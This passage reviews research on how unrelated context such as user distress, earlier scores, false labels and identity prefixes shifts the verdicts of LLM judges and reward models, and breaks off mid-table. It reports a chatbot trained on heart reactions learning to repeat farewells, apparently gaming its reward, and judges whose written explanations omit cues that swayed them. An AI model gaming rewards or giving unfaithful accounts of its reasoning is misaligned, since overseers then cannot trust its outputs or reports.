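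Shin and colleagues' score combines tact and judgment, so a change in the score can't show which of them changed. It adds up eight items, each worth up to four points, and converts the total to a 100-point scale. Four items measure encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone, and the other four measure warnings, which lower the score. If each of the first four rose by one point, the score would increase by 12.5, almost exactly the average effect of distress, even if the model kept all its warnings.

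Warmth can't account for all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's score with distressed users. The four positive items can contribute at most 50 points, so its average of 68.1 means that it gave these users incomplete warnings. Its average of 48.3 with calm users is compatible with either full or partial warnings. Separate results for the eight items would be more informative than the total.

The wording of models' medical advice also varies with what a patient fears. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compares the advice that three models gave to patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm who feared either a rupture or the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85% of its replies to patients who feared a rupture and 40% of its replies to those who feared treatment. It opened with a recommendation in 4.5% of replies about rupture and 30% of those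 about treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the opposite pattern for empathy, opening with it in 28% of replies about rupture and 48% of those about treatment. GPT-5.4 showed almost no empathy in either condition, but it hedged less and cited guidelines more often when patients feared a rupture. None of these measures shows whether the recommendation itself changed.

An experimenter could distinguish tact from a change in judgment by asking the model, in the same conversation, for a private numerical grade meant for someone other than the user. If the grade matches the independent evaluation, the softer reply was tact. That reply could still affect later grades if it stays in the context, because the model may treat it as an earlier verdict when it grades something else.

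### Emotion from an unrelated task

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separated the emotion from the task. It used the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test in which players repeatedly choose from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 each time but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 but are profitable overall. Players have to discover this from their gains and losses. In an earlier human study, happy players improved quickly at the start, while sad players improved more gradually.

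The researchers first asked a model to describe, in about 100 words, an imagined scene that would make it feel a particular emotion, without naming the emotion. One model described a friend who lost a job after months of hard work and was replaced by someone who had contributed nothing. The researchers then placed this scene at the start of the game conversation, as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling. The game instructions came next and were unrelated to the scene.

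Ho and colleagues checked the emotion induction by having models rate how pleasant and how intense the emotion in each scene was. The ratings for anger scenes clustered tightly and were clearly different from those for neutral text. Models also identified the intended emotion 96% of the time, and three people averaged 95% on a sample of 80 scenes. But the researchers told the models to rate the emotion expressed in the text, not their own. The check therefore confirms that the scenes were emotional and that models could recognise this, but not that the scenes put the models into any lasting state.

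In their main comparison, Ho and colleagues found that anger had no consistent effect on performance. They tested four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, each running three kinds of agent that differed in how they used past results. For each of the 12 combinations of model and agent, they compared anger with a neutral condition on four measures of performance. Two of the 48 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce.

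This doesn't rule out a small effect. The score over the first 40 rounds was lower with anger in nine of the 12 combinations, and about 2 points lower on average across all 12. The score is good choices minus bad ones, so a 2-point drop corresponds to roughly one choice in 40 moving from a good deck to a bad one. Each combination had only 18 runs per condition, too few to detect a difference of this size reliably.

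Some effects on how the agents played were larger. With the simplest agent, anger led Qwen2.5-7B to settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier (p = 0.0003), but led GPT-OSS-20B to settle later. Ho and colleagues looked for these patterns after finding no general effect, so some may be due to chance, but the Qwen2.5-7B result remains significant after correcting for all 12 combinations tested. Settling earlier did not reliably lead to better or worse choices afterwards.

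The design has two weaknesses as a test of incidental affect. First, the model played the game without a story in the neutral condition, so the comparison mixes the effect of anger with the effect of adding any story. Adding a dull story, presented in the same way, would address this. Second, the angry story appeared as the model's description of its own feelings, which could act as an instruction to play an angry character. Having someone else tell the story would address this problem.

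Gambling could also hide an effect that might appear in grading. The player receives feedback after every choice, so it can correct a bad start, and the emotional scene is soon only a small part of the conversation. A judge usually gives one grade and doesn't learn whether it was right.

Two earlier studies also tested models after exposing them to emotional text. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023), GPT-3.5 gave more biased answers on a test of prejudices such as racism and ageism after anxiety-inducing text than after happy text. This test is closer to judging than gambling is, but the model is several generations old and the test measured stereotypes, not judgments of answer quality. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) reports that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's self-reported anxiety and that mindfulness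 exercises then lowered it, though not to its original level. Self-reported anxiety may have little to do with how the model would grade.

### Pretending to feel something

Many experiments try to produce an emotion by telling the model to feel it. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) told models, mainly Qwen-3-4B, to pretend to feel a given emotion while making choices and judgments. Qwen-3-4B recommended harsher punishments in legal cases when told to be angry, and condemned moral violations more strongly when told to feel disgust. But neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much it relied on stereotypes.

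Models told to feel even mild fear never gambled, however good the odds. One model's written reasoning suggests why. Before answering, it noted that the user wanted it to act like a frightened human, then reasoned, "If I'm scared, maybe I'm more risk-averse." Such an inference about how fear affects people can produce a human-looking result without anything resembling a mood.

The 1983 experiments suggest that naming the source of an emotion so openly should have reduced its influence. But here the instruction made the emotion part of the task, so the model was right to follow it. Tak and colleagues recognise this difference and leave less obvious ways of inducing emotion to future work. They also added an emotional signal directly to the model's internal activations, a method discussed in a later section, but the effects were smaller and less reliable.

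Asking a model how it feels is a poor way to check whether an attempt to induce an emotion has worked. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making Llama-3.1-8B express emotions. When prompted to express an emotion, the model always chose it in a multiple-choice question about its current state. With one method that altered the model's internal activations, 72.7% of its open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion, but it chose that emotion in only 1.7% of the multiple-choice questions. So a model can write in an emotional tone without reporting the emotion, and it can presumably report an emotion because the prompt told it to.

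The side effects did not depend simply on whether the emotion was positive or negative either. Joy made models worse at resisting false claims and less careful about privacy, while anger made their language more toxic but made them less likely to leak private information. Researchers who tested only one positive and one negative emotion could mistake effects specific to those two emotions for a general effect of valence.

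### What a grading experiment would have to separate

One part of Li and colleagues' study comes close to the missing experiment. They had the user say something like "I've been feeling sad lately" in an earlier message, instead of describing the user's mood in the system prompt. The model replied, and the user then sent the Reddit post. The sadness had no stated connection with the post, and the results were broadly similar to those from the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the earlier message, and withheld judgment 16 percentage points more often when that message mentioned distress.

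However, the sad user was also the person whose behaviour was being judged, so the model had a reason to be tactful. A test of incidental affect would need to take the earlier conversation from one person and the answer being graded from another, and report the grade to neither.

The existing results don't predict the direction of an effect. Unpleasant text might lower the next grade, as a bad mood was thought to lower people's ratings of their lives. It might instead raise the grade, if the judge extends the leniency that models show to distressed users. Both effects could also occur in the same model and cancel out.

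## Reward models and the context before the answer

Tact can explain why a chat model goes easier on distressed users, but it can't explain a change in a reward model's score, because a reward model outputs only a number. Developers mostly use reward scores to compare answers to the same message, so the comparison stays the same if the context shifts every answer's score equally. The context does harm only if it shifts some answers' scores more than others, or if developers compare scores from different conversations.

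### Why a shared shift cancels

Standard reward model training uses a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other:

P(a preferred to b | c) = σ(r(c, a) − r(c, b))

Here r(c, a) is the score of answer a in context c, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. The context can include the conversation history, as it does in the version that Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, use. For a given question, the score has three parts:

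r(c, a) = q(a) + m(c) + i(c, a)

The first part, q(a), is the answer's score in a fresh context. The second, m(c), is the amount the context adds to every answer, and i(c, a) is any further effect of the context on this particular answer, known as an interaction. Subtracting one score from the other gives

r(c, a) − r(c, b) = q(a) − q(b) + i(c, a) − i(c, b)

The shared amount m(c) no longer appears. Suppose a programmer mentions the death of a dog and then asks how to fix a bug. Answer A has the better fix, but answer B is warmer.

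| Effect of the sad message | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sad message | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 73% |
| Lowers both scores by 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 73% |
| Lowers A by 1.5 and B by 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 43% |

The context effect on A is −1.5 in both of the last two rows, but B overtakes A only in the last. An experiment that scores a single answer measures the sum m(c) + i(c, a) and can't separate the two terms. It must score at least two answers to the same question to detect a changed preference.

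Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that adding a constant to every score under one prompt leaves the training formula unchanged. Training therefore doesn't put scores from different prompts on a common scale. Even a reward model that ranks answers perfectly could give all of them lower scores after a sad message.

The shared shift also cancels when developers use the scores in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, and the results are the same if all three scores are first lowered by 1.5.

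Demir and colleagues measured both the shared shift and part of the interaction. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in the user's or subject's race or gender, and chose requests where neither should matter, such as cooking instructions. A small model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model from the Skywork series scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. The analysis included only answers without demographic words, so the answer text was identical under both versions.

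On average, the same answer scored 0.24 points higher under the white or male version of the prompt, but the increase depended on which version the answer was written for. Answers written for the white version scored 0.33 points higher under the white version than under the black one, while answers written for the black version scored 0.15 points higher. These two increases average 0.24, and each differs from that average by 0.09, which is the size of the interaction in favour of an answer's own prompt. For gender, the interaction was 0.15.

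These interactions are small. If an answer to the white version of a prompt and an answer to the black version were otherwise equally good, changing the prompt from black to white would raise the chance of the answer to the white version being preferred from about 48% to 52%. But training repeats such comparisons many times. After 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, the model's yes/no decisions varied more with race and gender than before, and three LLM judges rated its open-ended answers as less even-handed. The interaction may not account for all of this, because the initial model had learned from examples that never mentioned people and gave unhelpful answers, and longer, more detailed answers leave more room for stereotypes.

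### Where a shared shift still matters

A pass threshold depends on each answer's own score, not on the difference between two scores, so a message that lowers both scores equally can still change which answers pass. If a company releases only answers that score above 0, answer B in the example passes without the sad message and fails with it.

Filtering across conversations has the same weakness. Developers sometimes collect answers to many different prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones as training examples. Suppose half of the conversations are sad and the answers are equally good in both halves. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed and sadness lowers them by one standard deviation. If the developer keeps the top 10%, only about 13% of the selected answers will come from sad conversations. The next model would have few examples of how to answer sad users.

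Average rewards can mislead in a similar way. The average may fall from one month to the next because users were unhappier, even if the answers were just as good. Scoring both months' models on the same prompts avoids this. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) scored ten versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, using a reward model that predicts whether users will react to a message with a heart. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions when Meta tested the versions on users. Han and colleagues suggest using this score, along with checks of helpfulness and safety, to decide whether to release a new version.

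A shared shift can also affect training on conversations with several turns, because the model's first reply becomes part of the context for its second. Suppose a useful but tedious clarifying question annoys the user, and the annoyed reply lowers the score of every possible second answer by 0.5, whereas a compliment would have pleased the user and raised every score by 0.5. If the developer adds up the scores for the whole conversation, the compliment gains one point over the question even if the second answers are equally good, so training would favour compliments. The shift cancels only if the developer compares second answers that follow the same history. This follows from the arithmetic, but how much it matters depends on how strongly real conversations shift the scores.

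### Identical answers for different users

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about the user changes the score of an identical answer. GPT-4o answered 127 questions without any information about the user. Three reward models then scored each answer once with no user profile and once with each of six psychological profiles. Each profile appeared before the question and listed the user's personality scores, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The researchers had derived the six profile types from Reddit posts.

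The condition explained 7% to 30% of the variance in scores, depending on the reward model. The table shows the average change from the score without a profile, in standard deviations.

| User profile | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed and vulnerable | +0.76 | −1.08 | −1.12 |
| Self-actualised | +0.77 | −0.91 | −1.09 |
| Nonconformist and sceptical | +0.71 | −0.89 | −1.07 |
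| Risk-seeking and detached | +0.61 | −1.16 | −1.12 |
| Supportive and conventional | +0.58 | −0.90 | −1.02 |
| Driven and assertive | +0.31 | −1.11 | −1.02 |

Harry and colleagues found that every profile raised ArmoRM's scores and lowered those of the other two models. They emphasise that ArmoRM favours the distressed user most and Skywork penalises that user most, but ArmoRM raised scores about as much for the self-actualised user, and Skywork lowered them about as much for the risk-seeking one. The opposite directions therefore seem to come mainly from the presence of a profile, not from the user's distress. A profile of similar length with no psychological content would have tested this. The clearest sign that the content matters is in ArmoRM, where the distressed profile had more than twice the effect of the driven one.

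The experiment had only one answer per question, so it measured shifts in scores but could not detect changes in ranking. Harry and colleagues conclude that training with ArmoRM would teach a model to prioritise vulnerable users, and that training with Skywork would teach it to deprioritise them. This doesn't follow if training compares answers to the same prompt, because any part of the shift that all answers share would cancel. A lower score from a reward model trained on pairs also doesn't imply that a vulnerable user will dislike the answer, because scores under different prompts have no common scale. The shifts could still do harm if scores are used to filter answers across conversations. For DeBERTa and Skywork, the shifts were about as large as the one in the filtering example. A follow-up experiment could score a reassuring answer and a direct one under every profile and check whether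 the difference between their scores changes.

The profiles were also probably relevant to some of the questions. Harry and colleagues wrote 50 of the questions so that the right answer would depend on the user's psychology, such as whether to confront a friend about their behaviour. On these questions, the profiles explained 22% of the variance for ArmoRM, 38% for Skywork and 60% for DeBERTa. They explained 3%, 6% and 23% on the other 77 questions, which came from international opinion surveys and mostly concerned political and social issues, where a personality profile has less bearing on the quality of an answer.

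The researchers want answers to adapt to the user, but also want an identical answer to score the same for everyone. These aims conflict because a generic answer is worse for an anxious user who needs reassurance, so a lower score may be correct. This could explain why two of the models gave lower scores when a profile was present, but not why ArmoRM gave higher ones.

### Prefixes and prompt wording

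Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on public preference data to compare two answers. They then added a short irrelevant statement, such as "I am a woman", to the start of one or both answers, rather than to the context before them. These reward models process both answers in one input.

Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B trained on answers from a legal advice forum on Reddit. When two answers were identical except that one began "I am a woman", the model chose that one 98.8% of the time. When the answers differed and neither had a prefix, the model picked the one people preferred 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to only the worse answer lowered this accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding it to only the better answer raised it by 9. Adding it to both changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. The results for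 "I am black" were similar: accuracy fell by 15 points when only the worse answer had the prefix and by 0.4 points when both did.

The cancellation argument predicts the near-zero change with matching prefixes. Some preferences may still have changed, since opposite changes could have cancelled out. The result also may not apply to earlier conversation, because the statement was inside the answer. Kumar and colleagues note that such information might appear in a user profile or earlier message, but they did not test those positions.

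The bias appears to come mostly from the training data. Different pretrained models favoured different prefixes, but training on the Reddit data made their preferences similar, and they then favoured "I am a woman" over both "I am a man" and no prefix. Models trained on machine-written answers from Anthropic instead favoured answers without a prefix, perhaps because a claim to be a man or a woman looks out of place in such answers. Training on extra copies of the data with randomly chosen prefixes greatly reduced the prefixes' effect on accuracy. Training with gender prefixes also partly reduced the effect of race prefixes, and vice versa.

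Pairwise training can also make a reward model depend on other features of its data. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied too heavily on answer length and compliance when ranking answers outside their training data. In one dataset, the models were also less accurate on new comparisons from users with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. A user's background is the same for both answers, so an equal shift in both scores can't explain the lower accuracy. The cause could be an interaction between background and answer, or this group could have preferred different answers.

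Rewording the prompt can change rankings much more. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) had reward models choose the more pleasant of two situations. Given the same general question for every item, five leading reward models were right 42% to 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, accuracy rose to between 69% and 79%. On a test of everyday moral judgment, more explicit instructions raised the accuracy of one model, INF-ORM-70B, from 39% to nearly 100%.

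These are interactions, since the ranking of the same two texts reversed when the prompt changed. The results show that a prompt can strongly affect a ranking and that a low score on an ethics test may reflect an unclear question. But the new wording specified which quality to reward, so the results don't show that irrelevant wording has such large effects.

### Positive words in the answer

A reward model may also favour positive language in the answer itself. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The models scored positive words higher than negative ones. Scores also differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly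 and strongly negative ones.

This preference is part of q(a), not a context effect. It isn't necessarily a bias either, because "love" is a sensible answer to the question. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. A few answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions.

Given the reversal, a sad conversation might change how much a reward model favours cheerful answers. That would be an interaction, so it could affect training. If the user's question is about the dog's death, a less cheerful answer is probably better. If the user has moved on to a bug in some code, the earlier sadness shouldn't affect which fix scores higher. Christian and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because "worst" is part of the question rather than the earlier conversation. Reward models may also treat single words differently from full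 answers.

### Labels from users' reactions

The cancellation argument assumes that people compared two answers to the same message. Some developers instead label single answers by how users reacted to them, but those reactions may reflect the whole conversation.

Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million messages from Meta's chatbot, each labelled by whether the user had reacted with a heart. The input included up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so the researchers raised the share in the training data to 10%. Users often gave hearts to end a conversation on a positive note, and messages that included "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

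A doubling like this could occur even if no user cared about the farewell, because users may be responding to the conversation before it. Suppose users give hearts to 0.4% of messages in pleasant conversations and 0.1% in others, whatever the message says. If 80% of farewells but only 20% of other messages come from pleasant conversations, farewells will receive hearts 0.34% of the time and other messages 0.16%.

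In principle, a reward model that processes the history could learn to separate the two. But each real conversation continues with only one answer, so the data never show how the same user would have reacted to a different one. Comparisons between two answers provide this information.

Han and colleagues then trained new versions of the chatbot using the reward model's heart score along with scores for helpfulness and safety. Giving the heart score a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions among real users by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish.

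Misplaced credit probably contributed to the extra farewells, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Some users may like a warm goodbye, and the rise in hearts shows that the reward model had learned something about what users respond to. The training method chose the best of four answers to the same prompt, so a context that made hearts more likely for all four would not have affected the choice. A learned preference for "bye" would have affected it, because the word is part of the answer. The conversation can therefore still influence which answer is chosen if the reward model has learned to associate the conversation's effect with a feature of the answer.

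Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, took their labels from users' follow-up messages. In a sample of 10,000 of these messages, 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. To get more positive labels, the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as signs of satisfaction, although these could also mean the user was still confused.

The researchers also gave a positive label to answers with no clear feedback if the user had responded positively within two turns and the topic was similar. This added about 12,000 positive examples. They checked 20 of these cases, and 90% supported the assumption that the nearby answers were good too. Without the extra labels, their smaller reward model was two percentage points less accurate on both chat and mathematics. Earlier satisfaction may therefore be a useful clue to the quality of nearby answers, but 20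 cases are too few to show how often a poor answer gets a positive label because the user was pleased earlier.

Negative reactions can be misleading too, because users sometimes respond angrily when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and correct 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000. Without the corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on tests where it should score a justified refusal higher, but rose from 72% to 97% on tests where it should score a helpful answer to a harmless request higher. The anger was a response to the last answer, not to earlier conversation, but the result shows that a few hundred misleading reactions can greatly change which answers a reward model scores higher.

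Training on users' reactions to single answers has the advantage of connecting each score to a level of satisfaction, whereas pairwise training leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined. Peng and colleagues' reward models were better than conventional ones at predicting whether users in different conversations would respond positively or negatively, which makes their scores more suitable for thresholds and filters. But if users are more generous after a pleasant conversation, a model that predicts their reactions well will give higher scores in that case, even when the last answer is no better.

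## Does telling the model to ignore the context work?

A developer who can't remove an earlier score from a judge's prompt might add a sentence telling the judge to ignore it. In published tests, such warnings have sometimes removed the influence, sometimes left it unchanged, and once made it worse. Step-by-step reasoning has had equally mixed results. A judge's written explanation can't reliably show whether a warning worked, because judges often change their verdicts in response to a label without mentioning the label.

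### A warning that raised both grades

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two instructions, a warning and a reasoning instruction, on one of their summarisation answers, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In the warning, they told the judge to grade "solely based on the rubric criteria" and to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, which they described as being there for tracking purposes. In the reasoning instruction, they told the judge to assess each rubric criterion separately, with evidence from the answer, before choosing a score. They ran each version of the prompt 100 times without metadata and 100 times with each of four earlier scores: 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

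| Prompt | Grade without metadata | Grade with an earlier score | Context effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | −0.462 to −0.395 |
| With the warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.479 to −0.435 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | −0.703 to −0.565 |

The warning made GPT-4.1 grade this answer more generously whether or not there was an earlier score. With an earlier score, the average grade rose from 3.817 to 4.043, just past the pass mark of 4.0. Without metadata, it rose from 4.245 to 4.500. The gap between the two did not shrink, and its slight increase, from 0.429 to 0.457, could be chance. A developer who looked only at the grades with an earlier score would wrongly conclude that the warning worked.

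The warning raised the baseline by 0.26 points, and the reasoning instruction, which did not mention metadata, raised it by almost as much (0.21 points). A simple explanation is that both instructions directed the judge to the rubric, on which this answer did well. This is simpler than supposing that the judge corrected for a bias it did not have, as Petty and colleagues' careful readers did.

The earlier score's effect on GPT-4.1's grades also varied by prompt, which the average doesn't show. Each additional point in the earlier score raised the new grade by 0.27 under the original prompt, by almost nothing with the warning, and by 0.51 with step-by-step reasoning. If the relationship is linear, the context effects after the lowest and highest earlier scores were roughly as follows.

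| Prompt | After an earlier score of 1.0 | After an earlier score of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.82 | −0.05 |
| With the warning | −0.45 | −0.47 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | −1.38 | +0.09 |

With the warning, GPT-4.1 apparently stopped using the value of the earlier score but still marked the answer down for having one. The warning therefore reduced the harm from a very low earlier score and increased the harm from one just below the pass mark. The researchers did not test the warning with the revision note alone, so the cause of the remaining drop is unclear.

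The narrow intervals come from repeating the same calls hundreds of times, so they describe only how GPT-4.1 grades this one summary. In the main experiment, the effect of the metadata varied greatly between judges and types of task, and the effect of a warning may vary just as much. One counterexample is enough to reject the claim that a warning reliably removes the influence of an earlier score, but it can't show that warnings usually fail or that step-by-step reasoning usually makes the influence stronger.

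### The same warning on category labels

The warning worked better when Kapetanovic and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 on the messaging-campaign data described earlier. The table covers the 219 samples that came with a false label.

| Prompt | Accuracy without a label | Accuracy with a false label | Change (percentage points) | Correct verdicts that switched to the false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
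| Original | 76.26% | 68.49% | −7.76 | 17 of 167 |
| With the warning | 74.43% | 74.43% | 0.00 | 7 of 163 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 68.04% | 62.56% | −5.48 | 20 of 149 |

The change in accuracy was 7.76 points better with the warning than with the original prompt (95% interval 1.83 to 13.70). With the warning, the change was exactly zero, but that is partly luck, since its own interval runs from −5.02 to +4.58. Seven correct verdicts still switched to the false label, so at least seven wrong ones must have become right to keep the number of correct verdicts at 163.

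On the other 222 samples, which came with the older classifier's own wrong labels, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% of the errors with either the warning or step-by-step reasoning, up from 11.3% under the original prompt. Without the labels, it corrected 29.7% with the warning and 36.9% with step-by-step reasoning. The labels therefore lowered the correction rate by 7.2 points with the warning and 14.4 points with reasoning, compared with 10.4 points under the original prompt.

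The rise from 11.3% to 22.5% is still useful, because people had established the correct label for each sample. A company that had to leave the old labels in the prompt would catch twice as many of these errors with either instruction. In the summarisation test, nobody established that 4.5 was a more accurate grade than 4.25, so the higher grades may not be an improvement.

The warning may have had the same effect in both experiments. The summary's grade stopped following the earlier number, and the campaign verdicts mostly stopped following the false label. The summary's grade still dropped overall, which has no obvious equivalent in a choice between three categories. This is only a guess from two tests of one model, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

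### Warnings in other experiments

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, report more consistent success. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B on seven biases, using prompts that described each bias and told the judge to resist it. Performance improved in 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, and fell slightly in seven. The largest gains came on pairs where the wrong answer cited invented academic sources. On these pairs, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude, from 71.2% to 82.8% for gpt-oss and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma. The standard prompt already told judges to avoid any potential bias, so describing the specific bias seems to help more than a general request for objectivity alone.

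But this test could not have detected overcorrection. The invented sources always supported the wrong answer, so a judge that penalized every cited answer would have scored well. Detecting overcorrection would require pairs in which the correct answer has the citation. The tests of confident wording and polished formatting have the same problem. Yin and colleagues also didn't measure accuracy on the same questions without the added citations, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors the citations caused and how many the judge would have made without them.

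Most of these cues are part of the answers. The cue closest to irrelevant context is a claim that most people prefer one of the answers. Warning judges about such claims raised accuracy by 1.4 points for Claude, 0.6 for gpt-oss and 5.6 for Gemma.

The position bias results show one possible sign of overcorrection. The warning told judges that the first answer is no more likely to be better, and to reconsider the second if they were leaning towards the first. With this warning, Claude gave the same verdict in both orders for 85.6% of pairs, down from 87.4%. It may have begun to favour the second answer, but this measure doesn't show which answer a judge favours. The drop is only nine pairs out of 500 and could easily be chance.

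The closest test of telling the model where the context came from used a conversation rather than a grading task. In one condition of *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026), a user asked the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then inserted up to 50 earlier replies in which the assistant answered "EU", similar to a history of rejections in which a judge repeatedly answers "no". In a second version, the user explained that they had written those replies themselves and that the model would at some point answer freely.

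| Model | Followed the instruction without the explanation | Followed the instruction with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

The fall for Llama is unlikely to be noise, although Camassa and Shiller attribute it to noise because they ran only 15 conversations for each history length. Even if each percentage came from only 15 conversations, a fall from 15 successes to eight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and the percentages actually cover several lengths. The explanation may have backfired because it mentioned "EU" again. It also didn't say when the prewritten replies would end, so Llama might have continued the pattern as if it still applied. A developer who had tested the explanation only on the other five models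 would not have expected Llama's results to fall.

Tests of anchoring on factual estimates also have mixed results. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models questions such as how much a pelican weighs, after an irrelevant statement such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." By their criteria, the irrelevant number anchored GPT-4o on about 13% of these questions and the smallest models on more than 60%. Conventional mitigation strategies did not eliminate anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite two further studies. Lou and Sun found that telling GPT-4 and Gemini to ignore the anchor did not fully remove its effect, whereas Sumita and colleagues found prompts that raise awareness of a bias effective across six cognitive biases.

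None of these tests clearly shows a model overcorrecting, as people sometimes do. This is weak evidence that models don't overcorrect, because the test where the warning worked best could not have detected it. On the campaign data, GPT-4.1 could have overcorrected by avoiding the false label, but its agreement with that label still rose by 0.9 points with the warning. The interval for this change runs from −2.3 to +4.1, so the label could still have had a small influence, or the warning could have caused a small reversal.

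### Step-by-step reasoning

Soumik found that step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 7.3 percentage points on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. The GPT-4.1 results don't necessarily contradict this, because Soumik's pairs had no irrelevant context around them, and a judge can become more accurate overall while remaining just as easy to influence. GPT-4.1's results on the campaign data fit this pattern. Across all 441 samples, reasoning raised its accuracy without labels from 48.8% to 52.4% but did not clearly protect its verdicts from a false label.

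Judges that reason before answering can still be badly misled. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), every judge reasoned step by step about whether a program was correct. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of correct Java programs, but only 59.8% after the researchers added comments that misdescribed what the program did. Adding the comment "correct code" raised GPT-4o's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 36.9% to 49.0%. Asking judges to write test cases first did not remove the biases. The researchers didn't test the judges without reasoning, so the results don't show whether reasoning helped or hurt. The comments were also inside the code under review, not in an earlier conversation.

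Reasoning helped much more in the experiments with prewritten replies. Averaged over conditions where the model had to repeat a fixed phrase, reasoning raised the rate of following the instruction from 2% to 68% for Hermes-4 70B and from 17% to about 64% for GPT-5.2. The user had stated exactly what to output, so a model could find the right answer by reviewing the conversation. A judge that finds an earlier score in its prompt has no comparable instruction specifying the right grade.

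Two examples of Hermes's reasoning show how it can still fail. In one, the reasoning identified the earlier "EU" replies as mistakes and concluded that the answer should be "USA", but the model then answered "EU". In the other, the user had asked for translations into Russian, but the prewritten replies were in French. The reasoning noted the conflict but treated the French replies as evidence that the user must have meant French.

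Models trained to reason may be somewhat less prone to anchoring, but the evidence is modest. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B anchored on 22% of all questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, both with extended reasoning, compared with 27% for GPT-4o. The models also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not explain even this small gap.

### Explanations that leave out the influence

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found that a judge's explanation can omit something that influenced its verdict, so reading the explanation may not show whether a warning has worked. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair, they added invented labels that gave the date or the type of author, then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

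GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the same answer 42% of the time. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels attributed it to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44% of the time with those labels swapped. The dates shifted Gemini's choices less, by 16 points on factual questions and four on stories. Both judges' explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

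*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by the same researchers, tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some judges did mention the labels, but whether a judge mentioned a label was a poor guide to whether the label had influenced it. These are some of the results for factual questions.

| Judge | Label | Change in how often it chose the first answer (percentage points) | Explanations that mentioned the label |
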